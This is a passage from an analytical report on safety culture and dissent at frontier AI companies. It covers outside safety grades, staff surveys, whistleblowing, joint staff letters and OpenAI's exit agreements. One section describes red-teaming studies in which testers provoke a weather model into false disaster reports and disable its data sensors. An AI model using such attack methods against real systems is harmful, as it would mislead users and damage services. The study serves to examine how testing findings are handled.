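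A reaction to failure can still raise a standard permanently, as accident investigations have done in aviation, or it can fade, as NASA's reforms did after Challenger. Whether the monitoring continues will be a useful test, because it is expensive and people will be most tempted to cut it after a long period without an alarm.

### Report cards from outside

The Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the results for the five largest Western developers in the index, scored on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

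| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

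Of the other four, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI earned a C+ in the previous edition and now scores just below that. Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could match or surpass people. This is consistent with Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

The experts worked mainly from public documents and news reports, along with answers to a survey that five of the companies completed. They graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and published their reasons without names. It acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' statements and has to assume official reports are true.

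Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, used the results to argue that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". A less worried panel might have given higher grades, particularly for existential safety. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, since a strict grader would mark every company down.

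But companies also get credit in the ranking for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, didn't return the survey this time, though the graders had much more serious complaints about the company. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls.

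The Index and the earlier study by Stelling and colleagues both put Anthropic's framework first, but the Index isn't fully independent support for the study. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, developed the indicators that the Index uses for safety frameworks and supplied some of the evidence, though the institute's panel decided the grades. The Index also uses news reports based on insiders' accounts, so a former employee's complaint can lower a company's grade, and that grade can then seem to support the complaint.

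The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect the Hugging Face breach, the pauses in training or the shelved model. It also warns that it may undervalue safety culture, which is harder to measure, because it focuses on practices it can document. A company could earn a good grade for its published procedures while its staff were, as Robinson put it, too busy sprinting to question them.

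## Surveys and interview studies of staff

Staff know more about how their company treats risk from day to day than its published procedures show. Since 2023, several groups have surveyed or interviewed them about this. Most of the studies are small, and staff who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. No group questioned the same people before and after they joined a frontier AI company.

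### Company researchers and academics

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the most detailed study of staff at frontier AI companies, and it concerns AI systems that do AI research. It is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked at non-profits, a start-up or other large technology firms.

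Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they disagreed about how close it was. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvements. The academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. The four former company researchers were divided.

All the company researchers said that they regularly talked with colleagues about AI improving itself, and that the company encouraged this. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves. A doctoral student said that anyone in academia who brought up the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A newcomer might therefore become more worried at a company than at a university, though Jacob Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests that this worry wouldn't necessarily lead her to demand more testing.

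Participants explained the divide in different ways. A former company researcher said that staff remember the objections people raised two and four years earlier, and have seen them turn out to be false. Some company researchers pointed to a selection effect, in which "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have investors to impress. These explanations could all be true, and 25 interviews can't show how much each contributes.

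OpenAI's heavy use of AI agents in its own research by August 2026 suggests that the company researchers did know something about how fast AI would improve. But they may still be wrong about how much care it needs.

In this study, a red line is a limit that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses it. One company researcher opposed fixed red lines, arguing that a threshold which sounds alarming today may turn out to be "not that big of a deal" when a model reaches it. It is hard to tell whether this view reflects learning or drift, because it might well come from someone who had learned that a threshold was badly chosen or from someone who had grown used to passing thresholds without visible harm, as NASA's engineers did with their O-rings.

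Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25, about 14 per cent, took part. Ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who already took the subject seriously were probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it, although the interviewers asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. Field alone developed the categories for the analysis, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

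Only three participants raised the conflict between commercial incentives and safety as a concern. The list of questions didn't include one about pressure at work, so others may have shared the concern without mentioning it.

Larger surveys have reached more researchers, but it is also hard to tell cause from effect in their results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) draws on a survey of 111 AI experts, in which those who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about the risks may have made the others worry, or they may have read about the risks because they were already worried. It is similarly unclear whether people who work at a company where colleagues talk about extinction became worried there or were worried before they joined.

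The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in industry, academia and government what worried them most. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers suggested they were not concerned about existential threat. This is compatible with the 10 per cent estimate in the 2022 survey mentioned earlier, since a researcher can believe in a 10 per cent chance of disaster and still name disinformation as her biggest worry because she sees it every day.

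GovAI's *Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices* reports a 2023 survey of 51 experts, including company staff and academics, on what companies trying to build AGI should do. Of these experts, 98 per cent agreed that the companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities and let outsiders audit their models. Company staff agreed with the proposals slightly more strongly, on average, than academics did.

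This is evidence against the idea that company staff care less about safety. But agreeing that a company should assess risks requires no sacrifice, and the tester's managers could have agreed with it on the day they cut her testing time from three weeks to eight days. A harder question would be how long a delay someone would accept for a particular test when a rival was about to launch.

### What happens to the faults that testers find

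Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did this work on generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They tested products such as weather software, a virtual fitting room and a therapy chatbot, and the study doesn't identify any of them as employees of a frontier AI company. The study is still useful here because it follows what happened after someone found a fault.

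Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious fault is expensive to fix. One tester at an outside firm said that on the fifth day his boss hinted that they should let the blue team, the defenders, win. Another tester had an eight-day schedule. If she found a flaw in the model's basic design on day seven, her managers would have the same reason to prefer that she not find it.

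Managers' reactions can depend on the type of fault, as they did with the weather software. Testers got it to produce entertaining false reports of weather disasters, and managers thought these might help promote the product on social media. The testers then got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied its data, which the defenders had no way to fix. The managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

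In other organisations, the rules of the test limited what testers could find. One man checked a social media company's comment-writing model against a list of keywords, and his team discussed nothing beyond the list. A crisis-management expert testing a government chatbot received between 4,000 and 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A model could pass either test and still give dangerous advice that contained none of the listed terms.

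An engineer in the study, who worked at an e-commerce company, said that her company put its shareholders first because violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out. It wouldn't be the least compliant company on AI safety, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". The saying David Evan Harris described to the US Senate, about a bear that eats the slowest company, reflects the same strategy. Both are evidence that people in the industry reason this way, but neither shows how common it is. The engineer also didn't work for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

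Familiarity can also make testers less effective without making them care less. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that people who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults where the training would lead them to expect some, so they become less creative and run into the model's defences. This effect of time inside a company differs from those in the earlier table, because a tester might still insist on three weeks of testing after five years in the job but find less in that time than in her first year. Outside testers could help with this, but a longer schedule might not.

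The testers often had little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. But some organisations responded well. When people trying out the therapy chatbot showed signs of distress, the team offered to meet them and arranged for a human counsellor to take over.

Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and recommendations, so they can't say how common these experiences are. The participants were 26 on average, and more than half had less than a year of red teaming experience, so few could have described how their standards had changed over a career.

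The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reports similar findings from interviews with engineers. The lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, found that the engineers knew and cared about the ethical risks but worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". She therefore doubts that more training for individual engineers would help. If she is right, engineers' behaviour can get worse while their personal standards stay the same, and a researcher who only watched them at work would wrongly conclude that they had stopped caring. However, people who have gone along with something they disapprove of have a good reason to tell an interviewer that they cared all along.

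### Whether insiders know where to take a concern

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit based in Berlin, has surveyed insiders at frontier AI companies about raising concerns. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the first results in August 2025, while the survey was still open, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview:

- 55 per cent worked at a company that says it has an internal whistleblowing policy but didn't know the policy existed.
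- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge how serious a risk was.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report and act on it.
- More than 90 per cent couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

Koch didn't say how many people had answered, and the number isn't on AIWI's campaign pages either, so the margin of error is unknown. If 20 people answered and 11 of them didn't know about the policy, the true figure for all staff could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 74 per cent, even if AIWI had picked the 20 at random. With 200 answers, the range would be 48 to 62 per cent. The unanimous result is uncertain too. If only ten people answered and none trusted the government, it would still be quite possible that a quarter of all staff did.

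AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own network and to people it could reach directly, and later added a public call, so the sample was not random. Some respondents probably already had a concern, or knew someone who did. They may have known more about reporting than their colleagues, in which case true awareness is even lower. But people who distrust their employer may also be more willing to answer a whistleblowing group's questions, which would make distrust look more common than it is.

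AIWI was also campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and Koch reported that every respondent supported this. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, quotes two respondents. One found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedures, and the other expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. Koch said in the interview that the second quotation was rephrased, so its meaning is more reliable than its wording. *Call on AI companies*, a 2025 post announcing the campaign, repeats both quotations and adds no further numbers.

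The finding that insiders doubt their own judgement is easier to believe, because it doesn't help the campaign much and an experienced tester says the same. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the interview and has donated to AIWI, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outsider in late 2022. He found the version with safety measures extremely easy to break, and the staff he dealt with wouldn't answer his questions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he realised that the company had better controls than it had told him about, and that its silence had given him an impression "way worse actually than the underlying reality". An employee on one team may know no more about another team's work than Labenz did.

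Koch also said that a senior person in a safety role rated this difficulty as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. He suggested that this was because junior staff work on more concrete problems, but warned that the pattern might come from a small sample. Samuel Marks said that more senior people at Anthropic were more concerned. If both are right, the most worried employees may also be the least sure they have grounds for a complaint.

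AIWI has since developed a larger survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI can take part. The short version takes five minutes, and the extended version takes another ten. To keep out impostors, AIWI uses dedicated entry links, asks trivial questions that only someone in the industry could answer, and looks for contradictory answers. It has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

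The new survey should give better figures on awareness and barriers, but AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, so the results won't show whether Anthropic's culture is better than OpenAI's. Respondents can skip every question, including the one about where they work. The privacy assurances are also slightly confusing, because AIWI promises to collect no metadata (technical details about a response) but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous employee who notices this might abandon the survey.

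*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Of those asked why, 42 per cent feared that the industry would blacklist them and 40 per cent feared losing shares.

The question covered concerns about a model's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so someone who once let a colleague's inflated sales claim pass would count among the 82 per cent. In the whole sample, 28 per cent said it had happened only once. "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of frontier companies. The poll is therefore weak evidence about safety at OpenAI or Anthropic, though the reasons people gave could plausibly apply at both.

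In the same poll, 72 per cent said they would support a memorandum calling for a pause. If most people privately favour a pause and most have also kept quiet in meetings, this could be pluralistic ignorance. The pollsters could have checked with one more question, asking what respondents thought their colleagues believed.

### Private conversations

Some reports draw on confidential conversations with insiders instead of a fixed set of questions. In 2024 the American company Gladstone AI published a report on AI and national security that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people for it, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Safety staff said privately that they worried about the incentives behind their executives' decisions. Some people at the companies estimated a 4 to 20 per cent chance that an AI incident would have global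 and irreversible effects during 2024.

No such incident happened, but this doesn't prove the estimates wrong, since even the highest was only 20 per cent. Gladstone AI itself described them as informal and probably biased. It also recommended strict new controls on AI, so it had a reason to emphasise the most worrying conversations. The report is useful mainly as a record that some staff had these fears before most of the public resignations.

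More recently, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Field and colleagues interviewed about as many people, but chose them differently. A reporter looks for people who have something to reveal, and can protect sources who would never fill in a questionnaire. Reporting may therefore uncover a danger months before a survey would, but it can't show what proportion of the staff is worried. Even if all of Mills's sources had worked at Anthropic, they would have been about half a per cent of its employees.

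In interviews from 2025, ten of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models that could do AI research in-house, and only four expected a public release. They mostly thought companies would do this to stay ahead of competitors or save computing power. Only six of the 25 people interviewed mentioned security or the danger of the technology spreading. By November 2026, according to Mills, staff feared that some unreleased models were too unsafe to release. The two reports suggest that the danger of the models themselves has become a more pressing subject inside the companies, but they involve different people and questions, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind.

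### Asking the same people again

People were questioned only once in each of these studies, so even a much larger sample couldn't have shown whether their views had changed or whether people with certain views were more likely to join or leave. Researchers would have to question the same people before they join a company, while they work there and after they leave. Chatman's study of auditors shows that researchers can follow new employees this way.

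Suppose a university asks 100 researchers, just before they join a frontier AI company, how many weeks of testing a certain model needs, and their average answer is six. Two years later, 60 of them still work there and now say four weeks on average. An ordinary survey of current staff would show a fall of two weeks. But the university can look up what those 60 people said at the start. If they averaged five weeks then, the 40 who left must have averaged seven and a half:

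(60 × 5 + 40 × 7.5) ÷ 100 = 6

Departures therefore explain one week of the fall, and the people who stayed really did change their minds by the other week.

Some of that change might have happened anywhere, so the university should also question researchers who turned down offers from the same company. If their average fell by half a week over the same two years, perhaps because several powerful models had come out without a disaster, only the remaining half week would look like an effect of working there. This estimate would still be rough because it assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and people who refuse a job at an AI company may follow different news and have different friends.

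The university should also follow up with the 40 who left and record when they sold their shares. If their answers changed again, the timing would help the university distinguish the influence of colleagues from that of money.

The questions have to stay the same. If a researcher wants eight weeks of testing in 2026 and 12 in 2028, the researcher may have become stricter, or the models may have become more dangerous. To tell which, the university could describe one imaginary model in detail and use that description every time. It should ask separately how dangerous the model is and how much testing it needs, since a person's view of the danger can change without a change in their standard, as David Robinson described. It should also ask anyone whose answer has changed why it changed.

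Finding enough people would be difficult. Koch thinks only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems. If the university invited 1,000 recruits and 14 per cent agreed, as in Field and colleagues' study, 140 would start. If 70 per cent of the remaining participants answered each of three later rounds, only 48 would finish. Those who dropped out might be the busiest or the most disillusioned, which would bring back the selection effect the study was supposed to remove.

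Anonymity is also harder to protect. A fully anonymous survey like AIWI's can't link a person's answers from one year to the next. Participants could sign each questionnaire with a code made from facts that only they know, but a start date and a job title might be enough for an employer to recognise someone on a small team. The university would have to keep the answers away from the companies and publish only averages for large groups.

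The companies could run such a study most easily, since they know who they are about to hire and can reach all their staff. But employees might not tell their employer that they had become less careful, and if they did, the company might not publish the result.

Taking part in the study could also change how people think. A tester who knows she will be asked next spring whether she still minds an eight-day test may think about it more than her colleagues do. The study would then underestimate any drift, though the extra thought might improve her work.

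The first round takes little work, because it needs only a short questionnaire for people who have accepted a job but haven't yet started. It is also the only round that researchers can't make up later, because people who have worked at a company for two years may not remember accurately how much testing they would have wanted before they joined.

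## Joint letters by staff

Since 2023, staff at frontier AI companies have used joint letters to defend a chief executive, demand the freedom to criticise their employers, oppose military uses of AI, and ask a government for the means to slow AI down. A joint letter counts only the people who agree with it, and it can't show whether anyone's standard has changed. But staff who sign under their own names let their employers see what they think.

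### What the staff asked for

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Fortune, 2023). By the end of Monday, almost all of the company's staff had signed a letter to the directors, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman. The letter called the directors "incapable of overseeing" OpenAI (Personnel Today). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that the staff threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the three directors who still opposed Altman reinstated him and resigned.

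On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies knew much more about the dangers of their systems than they had to tell anyone, and had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

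1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by blocking financial benefits a person has already earned.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
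4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding. The signatories accepted that employees should try an anonymous channel first once a good one existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until then. All four principles concern how employees can speak out, so someone who thought eight days of testing was enough could also have signed.

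In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff responded to Pentagon pressure on Anthropic to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons with a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes its appeal to the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same demands. The signatories thought the government was playing on each company's fear that the other would yield. They wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). This is close to pluralistic ignorance, and a public list of names is a good remedy for it.

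The largest letter by employees of several companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the world might need to slow down to gain time, but that competition kept each company and country from doing so alone.

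The signatories asked for a way to slow down but did not ask anyone to pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

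The cautious wording let people with very different views sign. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, commented that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development in the near future. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the letter could not have said much more without losing important signatories.

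Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement played down the danger, in criticism that Mowshowitz reprints. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, someone would close the bridge, and the engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it could offer.

### The missing details in "A Right to Warn"

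Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the thirteen had disclosed little about specific dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told The New York Times that OpenAI was racing recklessly, but Platformer found only one specific complaint from him in the article. He said some employees thought Microsoft had added a new GPT-4 model to Bing without testing it properly, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also said such letters contained surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice.

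The signatories had already given a reason in the letter, where they wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another signatory, told TIME that these agreements made speaking out risky even without the exit contracts that restricted criticism of OpenAI.

This is a reasonable answer, but people with nothing specific to disclose could give it too. Later testimony suggests that at least two of the thirteen knew more than they first said. Within four months, Saunders told the Senate about OpenAI's security weaknesses. Kokotajlo probably had in mind the Bing launch in India that Helen Toner and Rosie Campbell later described under oath. But confidentiality doesn't explain why the letter was vague about what safe development requires, since nobody needs secret test results to propose a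 minimum testing time.

Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, objected for a different reason. He wrote that colleagues had to be able to trust safety staff to keep their confidences, and that the letter was "a massive crack in that foundation". He had a point about the fourth principle, because an engineer who expects a leak may stop writing down her doubts about a model. But as TIME notes, his argument depends partly on OpenAI's leaders acting responsibly. If they ignore an internal warning, keeping it confidential protects them more than the public.

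Two years later Achiam signed "Pacing the Frontier". He said he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive.

### How many of those who could sign did so

About 500 people signed the 2023 letter at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, and 747 had signed by the end of Monday. Willison (2026) records in *Open letters about AI development* that "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories on its first day and 1,324 by 2 August.

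The table compares signatures with the best available headcounts. For the February letter, the signature counts by employer are from 28 February, as given in Mr Branding's blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the headcounts are from Axios. Andrew Trask calculated the July figures using headcounts from LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reprinted his calculation.

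| Letter | Signatories counted | Headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 747 at OpenAI | About 770 | 97% |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | 4 current OpenAI staff | Just over 1,000 | Just under 0.4% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | 93 at OpenAI | Under 10,000 | At least 0.9% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | 573 at Google | Nearly 200,000 at Alphabet, its parent | 0.3% |
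| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 546 at Anthropic | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 350 at OpenAI | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 199 at Google | 10,219 at Google DeepMind | 1.9% |

The 2023 figure is the most reliable, because OpenAI was small and reports agree on its size. The Anthropic figure is also fairly reliable. LinkedIn can miscount staff, but the share would rise only to 10.3 per cent if it were based on the roughly 5,300 employees reported when the company listed on Nasdaq. If people at each company kept signing at the same relative rates, about 11 per cent of Anthropic's staff and nearly 4 per cent of OpenAI's had signed by 2 August.

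Google's shares are much less certain. Its July signatories included people outside Google DeepMind, such as a security executive at Google Cloud, so 1.9 per cent is too high for DeepMind alone. The same signatories would make up 0.1 per cent of all Alphabet employees. The share for the February letter is misleadingly low, because most of Alphabet's employees have little to do with AI. If all 573 Google signatories had worked at DeepMind, which is unlikely, they would have made up about 5.6 per cent of its staff.

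The figure for "A Right to Warn" uses Calvin French-Owen's estimate of OpenAI's size that spring and leaves out its former employees, since nobody has published how many there were. It's also unclear how many people the organisers asked to sign. For all four letters, staff who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or not seen the letter in time.

### Who withheld their names

Whether people signed anonymously gives a rough idea of how risky they thought signing was. The thirteen signers of "A Right to Warn" were current or former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all withheld their names, as did two former ones. The only other current employee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name.

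When the February 2026 letter had just over 450 signatures, Engadget reported that about half of the signatories had withheld their names. The organisers verified that all signatories worked at Google or OpenAI.

In July fewer than a quarter of signatories were anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the first day's list, which has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The anonymous signatories included 67 of 191 at Google (35 per cent), 128 of 533 at Anthropic (24 per cent), 58 of 330 at OpenAI (18 per cent) and 11 of 62 at Meta (18 per cent).

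The lack of an official endorsement at Google might help explain the high figure there, but it can't be the whole explanation. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Google did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Meta declined to comment, yet its staff were no more likely to hide their names than OpenAI's.

Half of the people who signed the February 2026 letter did so anonymously. Most of the signatories worked at Google. If staff at each company had withheld their names only as often as they did on the July 2026 letter, about a third of the February signatories would have been anonymous. Signing therefore probably felt riskier in February, when staff were asking their own employers to turn down terms a powerful customer wanted. Some may have feared the government more than their employer, because the government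 was threatening to label Anthropic a security risk.

The risk of signing doesn't fully explain how many people signed each letter. Nearly three times as many Google employees had signed the February letter by 28 February as signed the July letter on its first day. Military work has divided Google's staff since at least 2018, and many people who don't build frontier models have strong opinions about it.

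### Signing alongside the chief executive

Anthropic employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did so alongside Dario Amodei and several other founders. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer also signed, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The letter asked the government for help and asked nothing of the companies themselves. Any slowdown would have applied to their rivals as well.

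Signing such a letter is unlikely to damage anyone's career, and on a team where everyone else has signed, refusing might be more awkward. The large number of signatures is good evidence that many insiders, including people who make AI more capable, worry about how fast it is improving. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, signed and commented that rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. But the count is little help in estimating how many signers would contradict their employer, for example by telling a manager that a launch had to wait.

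The first day's signatories included Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later and gave up his unvested shares; David Robinson, who later said OpenAI's culture was broken; and Amodei. In July, readers could not tell from the list which of the three would soon criticise his company in public.

The companies' support also makes it hard to tell whether staff pushed their leaders into endorsing the letter or signed because their leaders had already made the subject safe to discuss. Anthropic had published research in June calling for such tools, which suggests that its leaders, at least, were already convinced.

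The letter could still help someone who wants to object later. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An employee who knows that hundreds of colleagues are worried may find it easier to speak up in a meeting. She can also cite her employer's endorsement of the letter if the company later resists slowing down.

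On the first day, 70 signatories, or about 6 per cent, added an optional comment in their own words. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. Robinson later said much the same of OpenAI, in October. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but had seen it put pressure on companies to cut corners on safety.

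These people were willing to describe the pressure under their own names while still employed. But they mostly blamed competition, which their employers also blame, and none of the three identified a decision that his company had got wrong. A better test of independence would be a letter asking one company to put itself at a disadvantage, such as by delaying a particular model for three months while its rivals carried on. If 5 per cent of staff signed that under their own names, it would be stronger evidence that they were willing to contradict the company than the signatures of 10 per cent of staff at Anthropic in July.

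### Which way staff pressure can push

The February letter, which eventually attracted nearly 900 signatures, came closer to such a test, and its signatories did not get what they wanted from OpenAI. Altman told staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal, "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). OpenAI maintained that it had kept to the red lines.

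Google's staff had more success in 2018, when thousands of them protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that Google let the contract expire and published principles restricting such work. But Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, Nolan notes, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

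The 2023 letter was far more effective. Altman was back within five days, and most of the old board left, including Toner and Tasha McCauley. Investors were also pressing the directors, but the staff had bargaining power because OpenAI could hardly have continued without 97 per cent of its employees. The staff used that power to remove people whose job was to overrule the chief executive when necessary. According to Platformer, the new directors were more business-minded.

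Platformer concluded that most employees preferred to work at a more traditional start-up, partly because its commercial prospects would make their shares worth millions. Money probably mattered, but people also had other reasons to sign. Campbell feared that her colleagues would end up at the less careful Microsoft, and the signatories accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission. The board hadn't said that it fired Altman over safety, so the staff weren't knowingly asking for less of it. Even so, they weakened the company's internal oversight. Hirschman's theory explains why employees who can easily leave have influence, but they can use it to demand either more caution or less.

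The 97 per cent figure may also overstate how much staff agreed. Once 500 people had signed, anyone who sided with the directors had to consider that they might work under Altman again as one of the few who hadn't asked for him back. By Monday night, only about 23 people had not signed.

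## What speaking out costs: contracts, dismissals, reporting channels and the law

The few OpenAI employees who hadn't signed the letter could only guess how their dissent might affect them. People who left the company in those years were given exit papers under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised OpenAI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, the day of Jan Leike's posts. OpenAI expected departing staff to accept three conditions:

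1. They would not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives.
2. They would not reveal that the agreement existed.
3. If they refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, they could lose all the shares they had earned at the company.

Non-disparagement clauses are common in American severance agreements. A company usually offers extra money in exchange, and an employee who would rather talk can turn it down. OpenAI instead threatened to take away pay that employees had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

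The secrecy condition barred former employees from disclosing the other two. Even telling a reporter that an agreement prevented them from commenting would break it. When former employees declined to comment, a reporter therefore couldn't tell whether they were content or afraid of losing their savings.

Piper later published some of the documents. OpenAI had given at least one departing employee seven days to sign, and it could exclude former staff from the occasional sales where they could sell their shares. Exclusion could leave them with valuable shares they couldn't turn into cash. Gwern's later claim about French-Owen's shares concerned the same kind of power.

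Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AGI approached, and he refused to sign the agreement. He estimated that the shares he stood to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, and The New York Times later valued them at roughly $1.7 million. He could talk about the agreement because he hadn't signed it, and his comments on LessWrong helped make its terms public. He kept the shares, but he had expected to lose them when he refused to sign.

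The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He said that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. He may have been telling the truth, since chief executives sign many long documents without reading every page. If so, nobody had told him that his company was threatening departing employees in writing.

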